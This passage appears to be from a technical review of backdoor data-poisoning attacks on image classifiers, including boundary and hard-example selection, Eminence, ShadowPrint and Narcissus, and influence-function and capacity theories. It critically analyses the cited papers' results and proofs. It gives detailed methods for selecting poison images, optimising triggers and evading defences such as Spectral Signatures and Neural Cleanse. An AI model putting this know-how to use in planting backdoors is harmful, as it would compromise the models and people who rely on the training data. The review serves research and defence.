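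Poisoning more boundary samples helped surprisingly little. When He and colleagues raised the number from 50 to 500, the success rate of BadNets rose from 91.8% to 98.4% without a defence, but only from 18.7% to 24.2% after Spectral Signatures. They suggest that a larger selection must include images farther from the boundary, which are easier to detect. Replacing 30% of the boundary samples with random images raised the success rate without a defence from 93.6% to 98.5%, but lowered it after Spectral Signatures from 20.2% to 17.5%.

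The attacker's access to the data matters much more. In another experiment, she could reach only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, and poisoned 50 of them. The success rate of BadNets after Spectral Signatures was 8.5%, compared with 18.7% when she could choose 50 images from the whole set. After Neural Cleanse it was 8.4% instead of 23.7%. She had to be less selective because she was using one in ten of the available images rather than one in a thousand. Boundary selection still beat random selection, which gave success rates of 0.6% and 2.2%, respectively.

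None of the defences tested was designed to counter boundary selection. He and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who knew about the method could use her own surrogate model to check its confidence on the training images. They argue that she could not discard every image near the boundary, because those images are important for training, and that the attacker could respond by mixing in other images. They did not test either claim, and the first seems doubtful at low poison rates, because their own rule selected only 100 images for one target class.

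### Choosing images for a stronger backdoor

Other researchers select images to make the backdoor stronger, whether or not the poison is harder to find. In 2022, Xia and colleagues proposed one such method, the filtering-and-updating strategy, which uses forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies a training example that it had earlier classified correctly. As He and colleagues describe the method, the attacker starts with a random set of poisoned images, trains a model and counts these events. She then replaces the poisoned images that the model rarely forgets with new random ones and repeats the process.

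In the CIFAR-10 tests, this strategy raised the undefended success rate of Blend from 89.7% to 93.1%, as it was designed to do, whereas boundary selection lowered it to 86.5%. It also gave BadNets some protection against defenses, with success rates of 4.7% after Spectral Signatures, 8.5% after STRIP and 13.5% after Neural Cleanse. The improvement against Neural Cleanse was more than half of what boundary selection achieved. An image whose classification keeps changing during training probably lies near some boundary, so the two methods may select overlapping sets. The strategy is slower, however. He and colleagues ran it for ten rounds of 60 passes through the data, while boundary selection needed a single surrogate trained for 60 passes.

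Selection matters even more in clean-label attacks, where the model can learn to predict the label from the image's existing features instead of the trigger. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can choose better images by their loss, gradient size or forgetting events. All three measures require a surrogate model trained on every class. In *Wicked Oddities* (2025), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies images for only the target class and never sees those for the other classes. This could happen if a company collects photographs of plants from a different supplier in each region.

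They reason that a hard example forces the network to use the trigger. The network can learn the label of a clear photograph of a stop sign without the trigger, but if the sign is difficult to recognise, the trigger may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the images by how far a surrogate model's confidences were from the correct answer. Poisoning images ranked as harder produced higher attack success rates.

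That ranking uses data from every class, which their attacker does not have. They therefore replaced it with a score from a network pretrained on other images. The score of an image x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the target class:

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ (1 − cos(z, zᵢ))

Here z is the feature vector of x, each zᵢ is the feature vector of a neighbour, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. For one CIFAR-10 class, the score had a correlation of 0.504 with the surrogate-based ranking, so it is only a moderate substitute. In a second approach, the attacker trains a surrogate to distinguish the target class from unrelated images and selects the target-class images with the highest loss.

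On CIFAR-10, selecting images with the pretrained score instead of at random raised the success rate of a clean-label version of BadNets on ResNet-18 from 30.8% to 90.0%. Both figures are for 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class. Poisoning 1,000 randomly selected images achieved only 78.3%. The method also improved Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger. With 25 poisoned images, Narcissus succeeded 13.1% of the time using easy images, 56.2% using randomly selected ones and 89.7% using hard ones.

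It worked less well on traffic signs, which differ more from the pretraining images. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the success rate of BadNets on ResNet-18 rose from 5.8% to at most 10.9%. Some versions of the second approach did worse than random selection. For example, when the surrogate kept all the unrelated categories separate, the success rate of the Blend trigger on VGG-19 fell from 26.4% to 20.2%.

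Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the poison resisted defences on CIFAR-10, using a faint striped trigger. Under STRIP, predictions on triggered inputs looked similar to those on clean inputs, and the attack stayed stronger than one that poisoned random images throughout fine-pruning. They did not choose the images to evade detection, so hard examples need not be easier to detect than random ones.

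Later work combines the choice of images with the design of the trigger. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, 2025) redistributes the trigger's strength among the red, green and blue channels according to how sensitive human vision is to each. This strengthens the backdoor, while the choice of images helps make the poison hard to notice.

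Selecting atypical images weakens the undefended attacks in the work of He and colleagues but strengthens those of Nguyen and colleagues, probably because the former are dirty-label attacks and the latter are clean-label. In a dirty-label attack, an image near the target class already has some features that fit its new label, so the network relies less on the trigger. A typical image from another class has few such features, so the network relies almost entirely on the trigger. In a clean-label attack, typical images already fit their label, so the network relies more on the trigger when the image is atypical.

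This explanation treats "hard" and "near the boundary" as roughly the same, which neither group of researchers established. An image can be far from its neighbours in the target class without being close to any other class. He and colleagues applied boundary selection to two clean-label attacks, and it slightly lowered their success rates when no defence was used. For the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 90.3% to 87.2%. But they selected images from the class they wanted the network to misclassify rather than from the target class, so their experiments did not test whether hard target-class images make a clean-label attack stronger.

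## Triggers that move any input into the ambiguous region

Boundary sampling needs images that already lie near a decision boundary, and an attacker with little data may have few to choose from. Feng and colleagues designed an attack called Eminence to move any image there. The attacker optimises a single faint pattern so that images blended with it have similar feature vectors, whatever their class. According to their theory, these vectors gather in a small area within the band between the class prototypes. If the victim model learns to assign that area to the target class, every triggered image receives the target label.

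### One pattern for every image

The trigger is a pattern φ of the same size as the image. The attacker blends it into an image x with a weight α:

t(x) = (1 − α)x + αφ

Feng and colleagues tested blending weights from 0.05 to 0.2. They also capped the entries of φ to limit how visible the trigger is. The cap does not limit the total change to the image, because blending also fades the original. With a weight of 0.2 and a pattern of zeros, a white pixel drops from 255 to 204.

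To find φ, the attacker takes a surrogate model, keeps its feature extractor F fixed, and minimises the aggregation loss, which is the average distance between the feature vectors of two triggered images:

L(φ) = E ‖F(t(xᵢ)) − F(t(xⱼ))‖, for xᵢ ≠ xⱼ

The attacker starts with random noise, blends it into a batch of images from different classes, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern to move the images' vectors closer together. The loss doesn't use the images' labels or the target class, so the same pattern could in principle work for any target class.

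This is harder than adding one fixed displacement to every feature vector. An image at z must move by c − z to reach a common point c, so a single pattern has to displace different images in different directions. A linear feature extractor would make this impossible, because then

F(t(xᵢ)) − F(t(xⱼ)) = (1 − α)(F(xᵢ) − F(xⱼ))

and the pattern cancels out. Any gathering beyond the factor 1 − α must come from the network's nonlinear layers. The pattern might, for example, activate some neurons so strongly that the image underneath hardly matters.

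### Why the cluster might lie between classes

Feng and colleagues argue that mixing classes in each batch keeps the cluster from forming close to any one class. If the pattern moved features towards one class's prototype, the loss would rise for images from the other classes, so they expect the cluster to settle in a sparse area between classes.

However, the loss measures only how far apart the triggered vectors are. Suppose a trigger moves every vector a fraction λ of the way towards a point c. This multiplies every distance between vectors by 1 − λ, wherever c is. A cluster at the prototype for "cat" therefore has the same loss as an equally tight cluster midway between "cat" and "dog".

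The argument would work if the pattern could move each feature vector only a limited distance. If two prototypes are 4 apart and no vector can move more than 2, vectors starting at the prototypes can meet only at the midpoint. But the attack limits the pattern's pixel values, and a small change in pixels can move some feature vectors much farther than others.

Research on universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a network misclassify many images, suggests that the cluster may not be neutral. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found that such patterns make networks assign most images to a few dominant labels, although nobody had specified those labels. It suggests that this happens because the dominant classes occupy large regions of image space. *FG-UAP* (2022), which describes a perturbation designed to gather features, reports the same effect in every network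 tested, and the most common label was the one the network gave to the pattern itself.

These perturbations are meant to cause errors and do not minimise Eminence's loss, so the comparison is indirect. Still, if Eminence's pattern behaves similarly, its cluster may lie inside a dominant class. Feng and colleagues could check this by counting the labels that an unpoisoned surrogate assigns to triggered images.

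### Proposition 2

Proposition 2 states when all the triggered vectors lie in the multi-class band. For a pair of classes, let m be the midpoint of their prototypes and u a unit vector pointing from one prototype to the other. The distance of a vector z from the plane midway between the prototypes is |(z − m) · u|.

Now let z̄ be the centre of the triggered cluster, r its radius, and κ the largest distance from z̄ to any of the midplanes. For any triggered vector z′, we can split the route from the midpoint into two parts:

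(z′ − m) · u = (z′ − z̄) · u + (z̄ − m) · u

Because u has length one, the absolute value of the first term on the right is at most the distance from z′ to the cluster's centre, which is at most r. The second is at most κ in absolute value. Therefore

|(z′ − m) · u| ≤ r + κ

The same reasoning applies to every pair of classes, so every triggered vector lies within r + κ of every midplane.

The proof is correct, but the bound is useful only when κ is small. In the earlier example, the prototypes were at (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 3), and the point (0, 5/6) was equally far from all three. A cluster of radius 0.5 centred near that point, at (0.3, 5/6), has a κ of 0.3, so all its points lie within 0.8 of every midplane. If the same cluster is centred on the prototype at (2, 0), κ is 2 and the bound becomes 2.5. All three prototypes lie within 2.5 of every midplane, so a bound that large doesn't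 show that the cluster is in the ambiguous region.

Feng and colleagues assume that κ is small, a condition they call "prototype balance." They justify it with the argument about mixed batches, which does not establish it. They also assume that the prototypes point in sufficiently different directions, but the proof never uses this assumption.

The bound on the radius is also weaker than it looks. In the appendix, Feng and colleagues replace the distances in the loss with squared distances. If the resulting loss is at most ε for a batch of B images, they show that

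r ≤ √((B − 1)ε / 2)

For a batch of 128, this allows one image to lie about 8√ε from the centre, even though the typical distance between two images is at most √ε. The average can therefore be low even if the pattern fails to gather a few images. The bound also covers only the images in the batch, but the attack has to work on images the attacker has never processed. Feng and colleagues say in a footnote that they checked that the radius was much smaller than the spread of the clean features, but the footnote gives no measurements.

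The paper also contains two incompatible goals for the trigger. When Feng and colleagues define the problem, they minimise the squared distance between the poisoned features and the target class's prototype:

Σᵢ ‖F(t(xᵢ)) − μ_target‖²

This would pull the cluster out of the ambiguous region and into the target class. The paper later stresses that its method does not align features with any prototype, and its algorithm uses only the aggregation loss. The paper also says that a version of this loss was the one implemented, so the experiments presumably tested aggregation alone.

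### Results with five poisoned images

Most of the experiments use a poison rate of 0.01%. That is 5 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 10 of the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The victims were three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-13) and three transformers (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT), which process an image as a sequence of patches or similar units. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates, in percent, across the three networks of each kind and both ways of handling labels:

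| Victims | Attacker's knowledge | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | White-box | 94.3–99.9 | 99.3–100 | 98.9–99.9 |
| Convolutional | Gray-box | 96.2–100 | 99.4–100 | 99.8–100 |
| Convolutional | Black-box | 99.0–100 | 99.8–100 | 100 |
| Transformer | White-box | 93.8–99.9 | 99.4–100 | 99.9–100 |
| Transformer | Gray-box | 90.2–97.4 | 90.3–96.7 | 93.8–99.8 |
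| Transformer | Black-box | 88.1–96.6 | 87.4–96.3 | 90.7–99.6 |

On transformers, success rates are lower when the attacker knows less, as expected. In the gray-box and black-box tests on transformers, the attacker optimised the pattern on a ResNet-34, so the pattern transferred between quite different architectures. For the convolutional networks, the order is reversed on CIFAR-10, where the two lowest rates both come from white-box attacks. This may be due to chance, since the result could depend heavily on which five images the attacker poisons, and the table does not show how much results vary between runs.

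Feng and colleagues compared Eminence with other attacks at the same poison rate. On CIFAR-10, Eminence succeeded 99.0% of the time and the runner-up, Narcissus, 39.1%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, most of the other attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Most of these attacks were designed for higher poison rates. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had reported a 97.4% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, while Feng and colleagues used 5. Narcissus also triples the trigger's strength at test time, so the comparison is fair only if it included that step.

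Feng and colleagues describe their poison rate as an order of magnitude below those of the strongest earlier methods, but it is one-fifth of the 0.05% that Narcissus needed on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' earlier attack with blended glasses worked at about the same rate as Eminence, but it changed the labels and used a more visible trigger.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the strength of the trigger. It was modest at a blending weight of 0.05 and approached 100% as the weight rose to 0.2. The amount of surrogate data mattered less. The success rate was between 89.9% and 92.5% when the surrogate data equaled 5% of the victim's training set, and at least 99.5% when it equaled 15% to 20%.

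As with other optimised triggers, the success rates need a comparison with an unpoisoned model. The results tables include neither this comparison nor results for several target classes, so they do not show how much a network can learn from five images.

### ShadowPrint: gathering without a boundary

Some of the same researchers had already tried a very similar attack without any theory about boundaries. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poison in the Well*, called it ShadowPrint. It blends a pattern into the image in the same way, and the attacker optimises the pattern to align the triggered images' feature vectors, using cosine similarity instead of distance:

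(1/N²) Σ cos(Zᵢ, Zⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

Here Z is the vector of a triggered image at the surrogate's last fully connected layer. Feng and colleagues write that the attacker minimises this quantity, but that would push the vectors apart. Their stated aim is higher similarity, so the attacker must maximise the quantity or minimise its negative.

The proposed explanation for the low poison rate is that a network has to learn two things for a backdoor to work: that all triggered images belong together, and which label they have. In an ordinary attack, it has to learn both from the poisoned examples. If the trigger pattern already groups the images together, the network only has to learn the label, and a handful of examples may be enough.

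This explanation requires only that the victim can separate the cluster from clean examples well enough to give it a different label, so the cluster need not lie between classes. A compact cluster inside a class might also work if few clean images have similar features. Cosine similarity does not favor neutral features either, since vectors that all point towards one prototype are perfectly aligned.

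With a ResNet-34 surrogate and a ResNet-18 victim, the clean-label version of ShadowPrint at a 0.01% poison rate gave these results:

| Dataset | Change in clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.2 points | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.9 points | 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | −4.9 points | 99.9% |

All six figures are identical to those for Eminence in its gray-box, clean-label test on ResNet-18. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on all six, so some results may come from the same runs. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence, and it is unclear which loss produced the shared figures.

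In the ShadowPrint experiments on CIFAR-10, attack success ranged from 20.0% to 56.8% at a blending weight of 0.1 and from 99.1% to 100% at 0.2, depending on the surrogate and the victim. The amount of surrogate data had a smaller effect, and success was at least 93.3% even with 10% of the full amount.

In the hardest setting, the attacker had no access to the victim's data or architecture and optimised the pattern on a ResNet-34 with images from CIFAR-100. Against CIFAR-10 victims, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time on ResNet-18 and 85.9% on VGG-13. It reached 100% on both networks with Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 in image size and style, so the CIFAR-10 experiment is a fairly easy test of whether the attack works without the victim's data.

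### The cost in clean accuracy

Feng and colleagues claim that Eminence lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.5%. This is true of all the white-box and gray-box tests on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks. But across the three datasets, the loss was larger in 32 of the 54 results for convolutional networks, including every result on Tiny ImageNet, where losses ranged from 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points. ResNet-34 had the largest loss, in the white-box, dirty-label test. The transformers lost at most 1.5 points.

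Ten poisoned images among 100,000 seem unlikely to reduce a network's accuracy by seven points, and if they did, 50 should reduce it noticeably more. Feng and colleagues tested ShadowPrint with both numbers, using dirty labels and a ResNet-34 surrogate. ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 50.8% to 45.4% with 10 poisoned images and to 45.8% with 50. Accuracy also differed little between 10 and 50 images in most of their other comparisons on that dataset, although for one ResNet-34 victim it dropped from 48.1% to 45.6%.

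Zeng and colleagues also poisoned 50 Tiny ImageNet images, and their ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell only 0.17 points, from 64.82% to 64.65%. The most likely explanation for the large drops is that the clean and poisoned networks were trained differently. If so, the poison may barely reduce clean accuracy, as Feng and colleagues claim, but confirming this on Tiny ImageNet would require them to compare poisoned and clean networks trained under the same settings, preferably over several runs.

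### What the clean-label version can mean

Feng and colleagues briefly describe the clean-label version of Eminence. The attacker adds the trigger but keeps each image's original label, and the class regions then "bulge outward to cover the band". Taken literally, this description could not produce a backdoor with a chosen target. If the attacker poisoned five images from five classes, the network would be trained on five different labels for nearly the same feature vector, and the poisoned images would not favor the target class.

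This version makes sense if all the poisoned images come from the target class, because only that class's region would then need to expand. Feng and colleagues state this condition for ShadowPrint, and the high success rates for Eminence suggest that it applies there too.

Under this reading, gathering removes much of the usual disadvantage of clean-label attacks, which is that the network can learn the label without the trigger. If the trigger gives a bird and a lorry almost the same feature vector, the bird's own features predict the label less well. Training on a triggered bird labelled "bird" then has nearly the same effect as training on a triggered lorry relabelled "bird". This could explain why clean-label and dirty-label success rates are usually within a few points of each other.

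The explanation assumes that the victim's features behave like the surrogate's. A victim trained from scratch starts with no useful features and may learn to recognise the bird before the trigger begins to dominate. It might also learn the trigger as a separate feature, as in BadNets.

The poison also makes up a larger share of the target class in the datasets with more classes. Five poisoned images are 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class but 1% of a CIFAR-100 class, which has only 500 images. In Tiny ImageNet, ten images are 2% of a class. This may be one reason the clean-label attack did no worse on those datasets.

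### Narcissus: aiming inside the target class

Zeng and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. They thought earlier clean-label attacks were inefficient because the trigger had nothing to do with the target class. In their CIFAR-10 tests, such attacks needed to poison about 70% of the target class to succeed more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%, which would warn a victim who checked each class separately.

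Narcissus instead finds a trigger δ that makes images of the target class t look even more typical of it. Over the available target-class images x, the attacker minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t)

where f is the surrogate model and ℓ is its classification loss. The images already have the correct label, so the optimisation strengthens evidence for that label instead of trying to change it. In terms of a linear head, the trigger moves feature vectors in directions that increase the target class's margin. Zeng and colleagues say that the trigger points towards the inside of the class and depends less on where the decision boundaries lie.

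The attacker needs no training images from classes other than the target. For the CIFAR-10 attack, Zeng and colleagues trained a surrogate model on Tiny ImageNet, whose classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's, and then fine-tuned it for five passes on the target-class images. They limited the trigger to changing each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, added it to a few target-class images and left their labels unchanged. At test time they tripled the trigger's strength, allowing changes of up to 48 steps. Without the fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 85.9% of the time.

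The full method produced these results on ResNet-18 victims:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.4% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the best of the other clean-label attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time and was tested only on images from one source class. Zeng and colleagues suggest that PubFig was easier partly because faces vary less than the objects in the other datasets, and partly because its larger images give the trigger more room.

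They also tested all nine pairings of three network designs as surrogate and victim. The success rate was at least 82.1% in every pairing, and using the victim's own design as the surrogate did not always give the best result. Surrogates that classified images more accurately produced stronger triggers. This fits the idea that the attacker needs a good representation of the target class more than a copy of the victim's boundaries.

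Narcissus attackers must optimise a new trigger for each target class, whereas an Eminence pattern could be reused with another target. But the Narcissus trigger already resembles evidence for the target label, so the victim model does not have to learn to associate an arbitrary cluster with that label. Both attacks work with very few poisoned images, even though Narcissus does not try to reach the ambiguous region, so a low poison rate is weak evidence that a trigger exploits sparsity between classes.

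The trigger strengthens features of the target class, so a defence may have trouble separating the trigger from those features. Zeng and colleagues used a method that repeatedly reconstructs triggers and trains the network to ignore them. It began removing recognisable features of the classes before it had eliminated the backdoor. In later tests in *RPP* (2026), Spectral Signatures detected 12.1% of Narcissus's poisoned images, compared with 93.1% of those in BadNets, but another defence, ASSET, detected 92.1% of the Narcissus images while wrongly flagging 4.3% of clean ones.

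## Why a few poisoned boundary points might shift a classifier

Five poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for the Eminence attack to succeed in most tests. Feng and colleagues explain this with a theorem, Proposition 1. Under this theorem, if an attacker relabels k points in the ambiguous band as the target class, the chance that the retrained classifier fails to assign a point in the band to that class falls exponentially with k. Clean accuracy falls at most in proportion to k/N, where N is the number of training examples. The proof uses influence functions and makes some assumptions that deep networks don't meet.

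### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if someone added or removed one training example, without retraining the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(θ) for its average loss on clean data. At the minimum, the slope of L is zero. A poisoned example with loss ℓ adds a small slope of its own, ∇ℓ/N, and the minimum moves until the two slopes cancel. Near the old minimum, a parameter change Δθ produces a slope of HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Therefore

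Δθ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

In a model with one parameter, a poisoned point shifts that parameter by the gradient of the point's loss divided by the product of the curvature and N, the number of training points. If the gradient is 1 and N is 50,000, the parameter moves by 0.00002 when the curvature is 1 and by 0.0002 when it is 0.1. A poisoned point therefore has the most effect in directions of low curvature, where the clean data barely constrain the model.

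*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gives the corresponding formula for the influence of one training example on the loss at a test example. The formula multiplies this shift by the test example's gradient.

Feng and colleagues add up the shifts from all k poisons and multiply the sum by the learning rate. But the proposition assumes that training converges, and the inverse Hessian describes where it ends. The learning rate is only the size of one step along the way, so it should drop out, and the formulas below omit it.

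### From the premises to the two conclusions

The proof states five premises:

1. The head is linear.
2. No feature vector is longer than R, and no example's loss gradient is longer than G.
3. The clean loss is strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least λ in every direction.
4. The share of clean examples with margins within t of zero is at most νt.
5. The poisons act independently, so the total parameter change is a sum of k separate contributions of limited size.

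The accuracy result follows from the first four premises. One poisoned point can move the parameters by at most G/(Nλ), so k of them can move the parameters by at most ρ = kG/(Nλ). This shift changes any score on a clean image by at most Rρ and any margin by at most 2Rρ. Only clean images with margins below 2Rρ can become misclassified, and premise 4 limits their share to 2νRρ, which is proportional to k/N. The bound covers only additional errors, because even an unpoisoned model misclassifies some images.

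For the attack result, take a point in the band where the target class's score trails the original class's by at most ε. Poison i reduces this deficit by a random amount Yᵢ, which averages μ and never exceeds B in size. (This μ has nothing to do with the class prototypes.) Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average, gives

Pr[Y₁ + … + Yₖ < kμ/2] ≤ exp(−kμ²/8B²)

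Outside these unlucky cases, the target class gains at least kμ/2 on its rival. If kμ/2 is larger than ε, it overtakes.

The argument also holds only if μ is positive. Feng and colleagues say only that the attack is constructed to make μ positive, though proving this is much of what a theory of the attack should do. A positive μ is plausible for a single gradient step on the head, where a poison with features z′ raises the target's relative score at z in proportion to z · z′. ResNet features are never negative, so z · z′ is never negative either. However, the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign.

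The exponential bound also falls slowly as poisons are added. Its rate, μ²/8B², is at most 1/8 because an average can't exceed the maximum. Even in that best case, the bound allows a failure probability of 54% with 5 poisons and 29% with 10, and it takes 24 to bring it below 5%. For an extremely thin band, a tighter use of the same inequality would need only 6. The figures of 24 and 6 both assume that nearly every poison has the largest possible effect.

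Hoeffding's inequality also averages over random choices of poison for one fixed point. In a single training run, all the points in the band share the same poisons, so they might all flip or all fail to flip. The proof compares the target class only with the original class, but a third class could outscore both, as happens at the other classes' prototypes in the two-class band.

### How thin the band has to be

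The condition kμ/2 > ε depends on the size of the training set. By the influence formula, one poison's effect is proportional to 1/N, so we can write μ = m/N, where m stays the same as N grows. Five poisons among 50,000 examples then give

kμ/2 = 5m/100,000 = 0.00005m

If m is 10, the proof covers only points where the target class's score trails by less than 0.0005. With two classes, that means confidences of about 50.01% and 49.99%. The threshold He et al. use for a boundary sample corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. To cover a band that wide with five poisons, m would have to be about 8,000.

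A value that large is possible if the curvature λ is very small, but that also weakens the accuracy guarantee. The poisons can raise the target's relative score by at most 2Rρ, which also limits the damage to clean margins. If they shift the scores by 0.41, the proof's bound on additional clean errors is at least 0.41ν, or about 4% when ν is 0.1. The proof includes no mechanism that moves triggered inputs more than clean ones, so it protects clean accuracy only by assuming that few clean images lie near the boundary.

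### Do deep networks meet the premises?

The proof assumes a linear head, which most image classifiers have. It also assumes that feature vectors stay fixed while the parameters change, but a network trained on poisoned data can learn new features, as the BadNets traffic-sign network did. The proof therefore applies better to retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network than to training the whole network.

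Assuming bounded features and gradients is reasonable for any particular network, though the bounds R and G could be large. The fourth premise is hard to assess without a value for ν.

Feng and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex to keep the analysis tractable, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It fails even for the head alone. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the softmax confidences unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. If the head classifies every training example correctly, cross-entropy also keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no minimum at which to measure curvature. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, solves both problems for the head but does not make the loss of a whole network convex.

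*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on weight decay and the choice of test points. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of this fragility still unclear. They re-examined the earlier experiments, beginning with cases where the loss is convex, and questioned the procedures used to validate the estimates. It is therefore uncertain how well the formula works for the networks that Feng and colleagues attacked.

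The independence assumption is least plausible for Eminence, because its trigger gives all the poisoned images similar features. Once a network has learned to label one of them, the next contributes little. This redundancy doesn't necessarily hurt the attack, since learning one image may be enough to learn the rest, but it undermines the derivation of the exponential.

### Do boundary points produce larger updates?

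Feng and colleagues argue that a relabelled boundary point changes the parameters more than a point deep inside a class. We can check part of this claim directly. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, let p be the model's confidence in the target class. The gradient with respect to the two scores is (p − 1, 1 − p), and its length is √2(1 − p). For a poisoned example relabelled as the target, this gives:

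| Position before retraining | Confidence in the target | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| At the boundary | 50% | 0.71 |
| Deep inside the other class | Nearly 0% | 1.41 |
| Deep inside the target class | 99% | 0.014 |

The gradient for the head's weights is this gradient multiplied by the feature vector, so if two points' feature vectors have equal length, the one deep inside the other class still produces a gradient twice as large as the one at the boundary. This agrees with He and colleagues' support-vector model, in which the more distant poison moved the boundary further.

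A boundary point could still have an advantage because it needs a much smaller shift to change its label, and it may also lie in a direction where the loss has little curvature. The curvature in that direction would have to be about 20 times lower for the point to produce ten times the parameter change despite its smaller gradient. Such low curvature is plausible in directions where the clean data vary little, but those directions do not necessarily lead towards another class.

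The paper's introduction reports that a relabelled boundary point changed the parameters by an order of magnitude more than "an interior point of equal norm" did. It doesn't say whether the interior point was also relabelled. If the interior point was an ordinary member of the target class, classified with 95% confidence, the gradients alone would explain the tenfold difference, and relabelling a point from almost anywhere else would produce it too.

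The introduction also describes controlled experiments in which five to ten poisons raised the probability of capturing all the boundary points to above 95%. Neither measurement appears in the evaluation or the appendices, and the ablation tests do not vary the number of poisons. Feng and colleagues therefore show that the attack often works with very few poisoned images, but not that its failure rate falls exponentially as the number of poisoned images increases.

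### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, attribute backdoors to a classifier's spare capacity rather than to nearness to a boundary. They argue that a flexible classifier can handle all ordinary inputs correctly and still have room to learn arbitrary labels for inputs that never occur naturally. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of such inputs to which a family of classifiers can give every combination of labels while agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability one.

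With two classes and a learner that minimises training error, a backdoor can succeed if and only if the memorization capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that an allowed trigger can produce. For example, if every clean feature vector has a zero in its last entry and the trigger changes that entry to 1, a linear classifier can put any weight on the entry without changing its scores on clean data. It can therefore learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data. If the clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s.

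The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger direction works if there are enough unused dimensions relative to s and the clean margin. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) goes further, giving a proof for linear classifiers that uses a single poison along a random direction. The poison has to be strong enough that it must influence the learned classifier. A bound on the length of feature vectors, like Feng and colleagues' second premise, limits this strategy.

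A classifier has no spare capacity to fit a backdoor if the data fill a convex region and its decision boundary must be flat and pass through the origin. But a classifier that can switch labels along a line more often than the true rule requires can use the extra switches to fit a backdoor, even when clean data cover the whole line.

In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the training set, because the learner must fit every example if it can. Adding clean data therefore doesn't let it ignore the poison. The influence formula gives the opposite result because it treats each poisoned example as a small contribution to an average. A network trained until it makes almost no training errors is probably closer to Manoj and Blum's learner.

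The theorem explains why backdoors are possible, but not why five images suffice. The number of poisons it guarantees to be enough grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many points a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear head with 512 features, the VC dimension is about 512, so guaranteeing a 90% success rate would require roughly 5,000 poisons, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. This number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

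### Sparse directions

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study regions where clean data are rare, rather than absent as in the spare-capacity argument. Their trigger adds the same displacement to every input or feature vector. Their bounds depend on how often clean examples lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class mean in the trigger's direction. When such examples are rare, triggered and clean data hardly overlap, and a sufficiently flexible model can fit both.

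For a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is therefore the one in which clean data become rare fastest. If the classes are normally distributed, this is the direction of smallest variance. If the data don't vary in some direction, even a tiny trigger can succeed. The single bright pixel in BadNets's MNIST experiment fits this explanation well, because that pixel never varies in ordinary digits.

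Wang and colleagues tested the theory on two classes of points in a plane. The class means were 6 apart horizontally, and each class had a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They poisoned 20% of 100 training points. Triggered inputs produced the fewest errors when the trigger moved them vertically, at right angles to the line between the means. A vertical trigger of length 3 covers about 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for a horizontal one, and it moves points out of their cluster without bringing them towards the other. This counts against the idea that a trigger must move inputs from one class towards another, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the angle from that of the low variance.

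Their evidence from images is weaker. On CIFAR-10, they found that WaNet and two adaptive attacks caused larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than BadNets did. But they calculated relative change by dividing by the standard deviation, which inflates it where the variance is low. They also took the pattern to confirm that these attacks are more effective than BadNets, although BadNets succeeded more often than both adaptive attacks in He and colleagues' tests without defenses.

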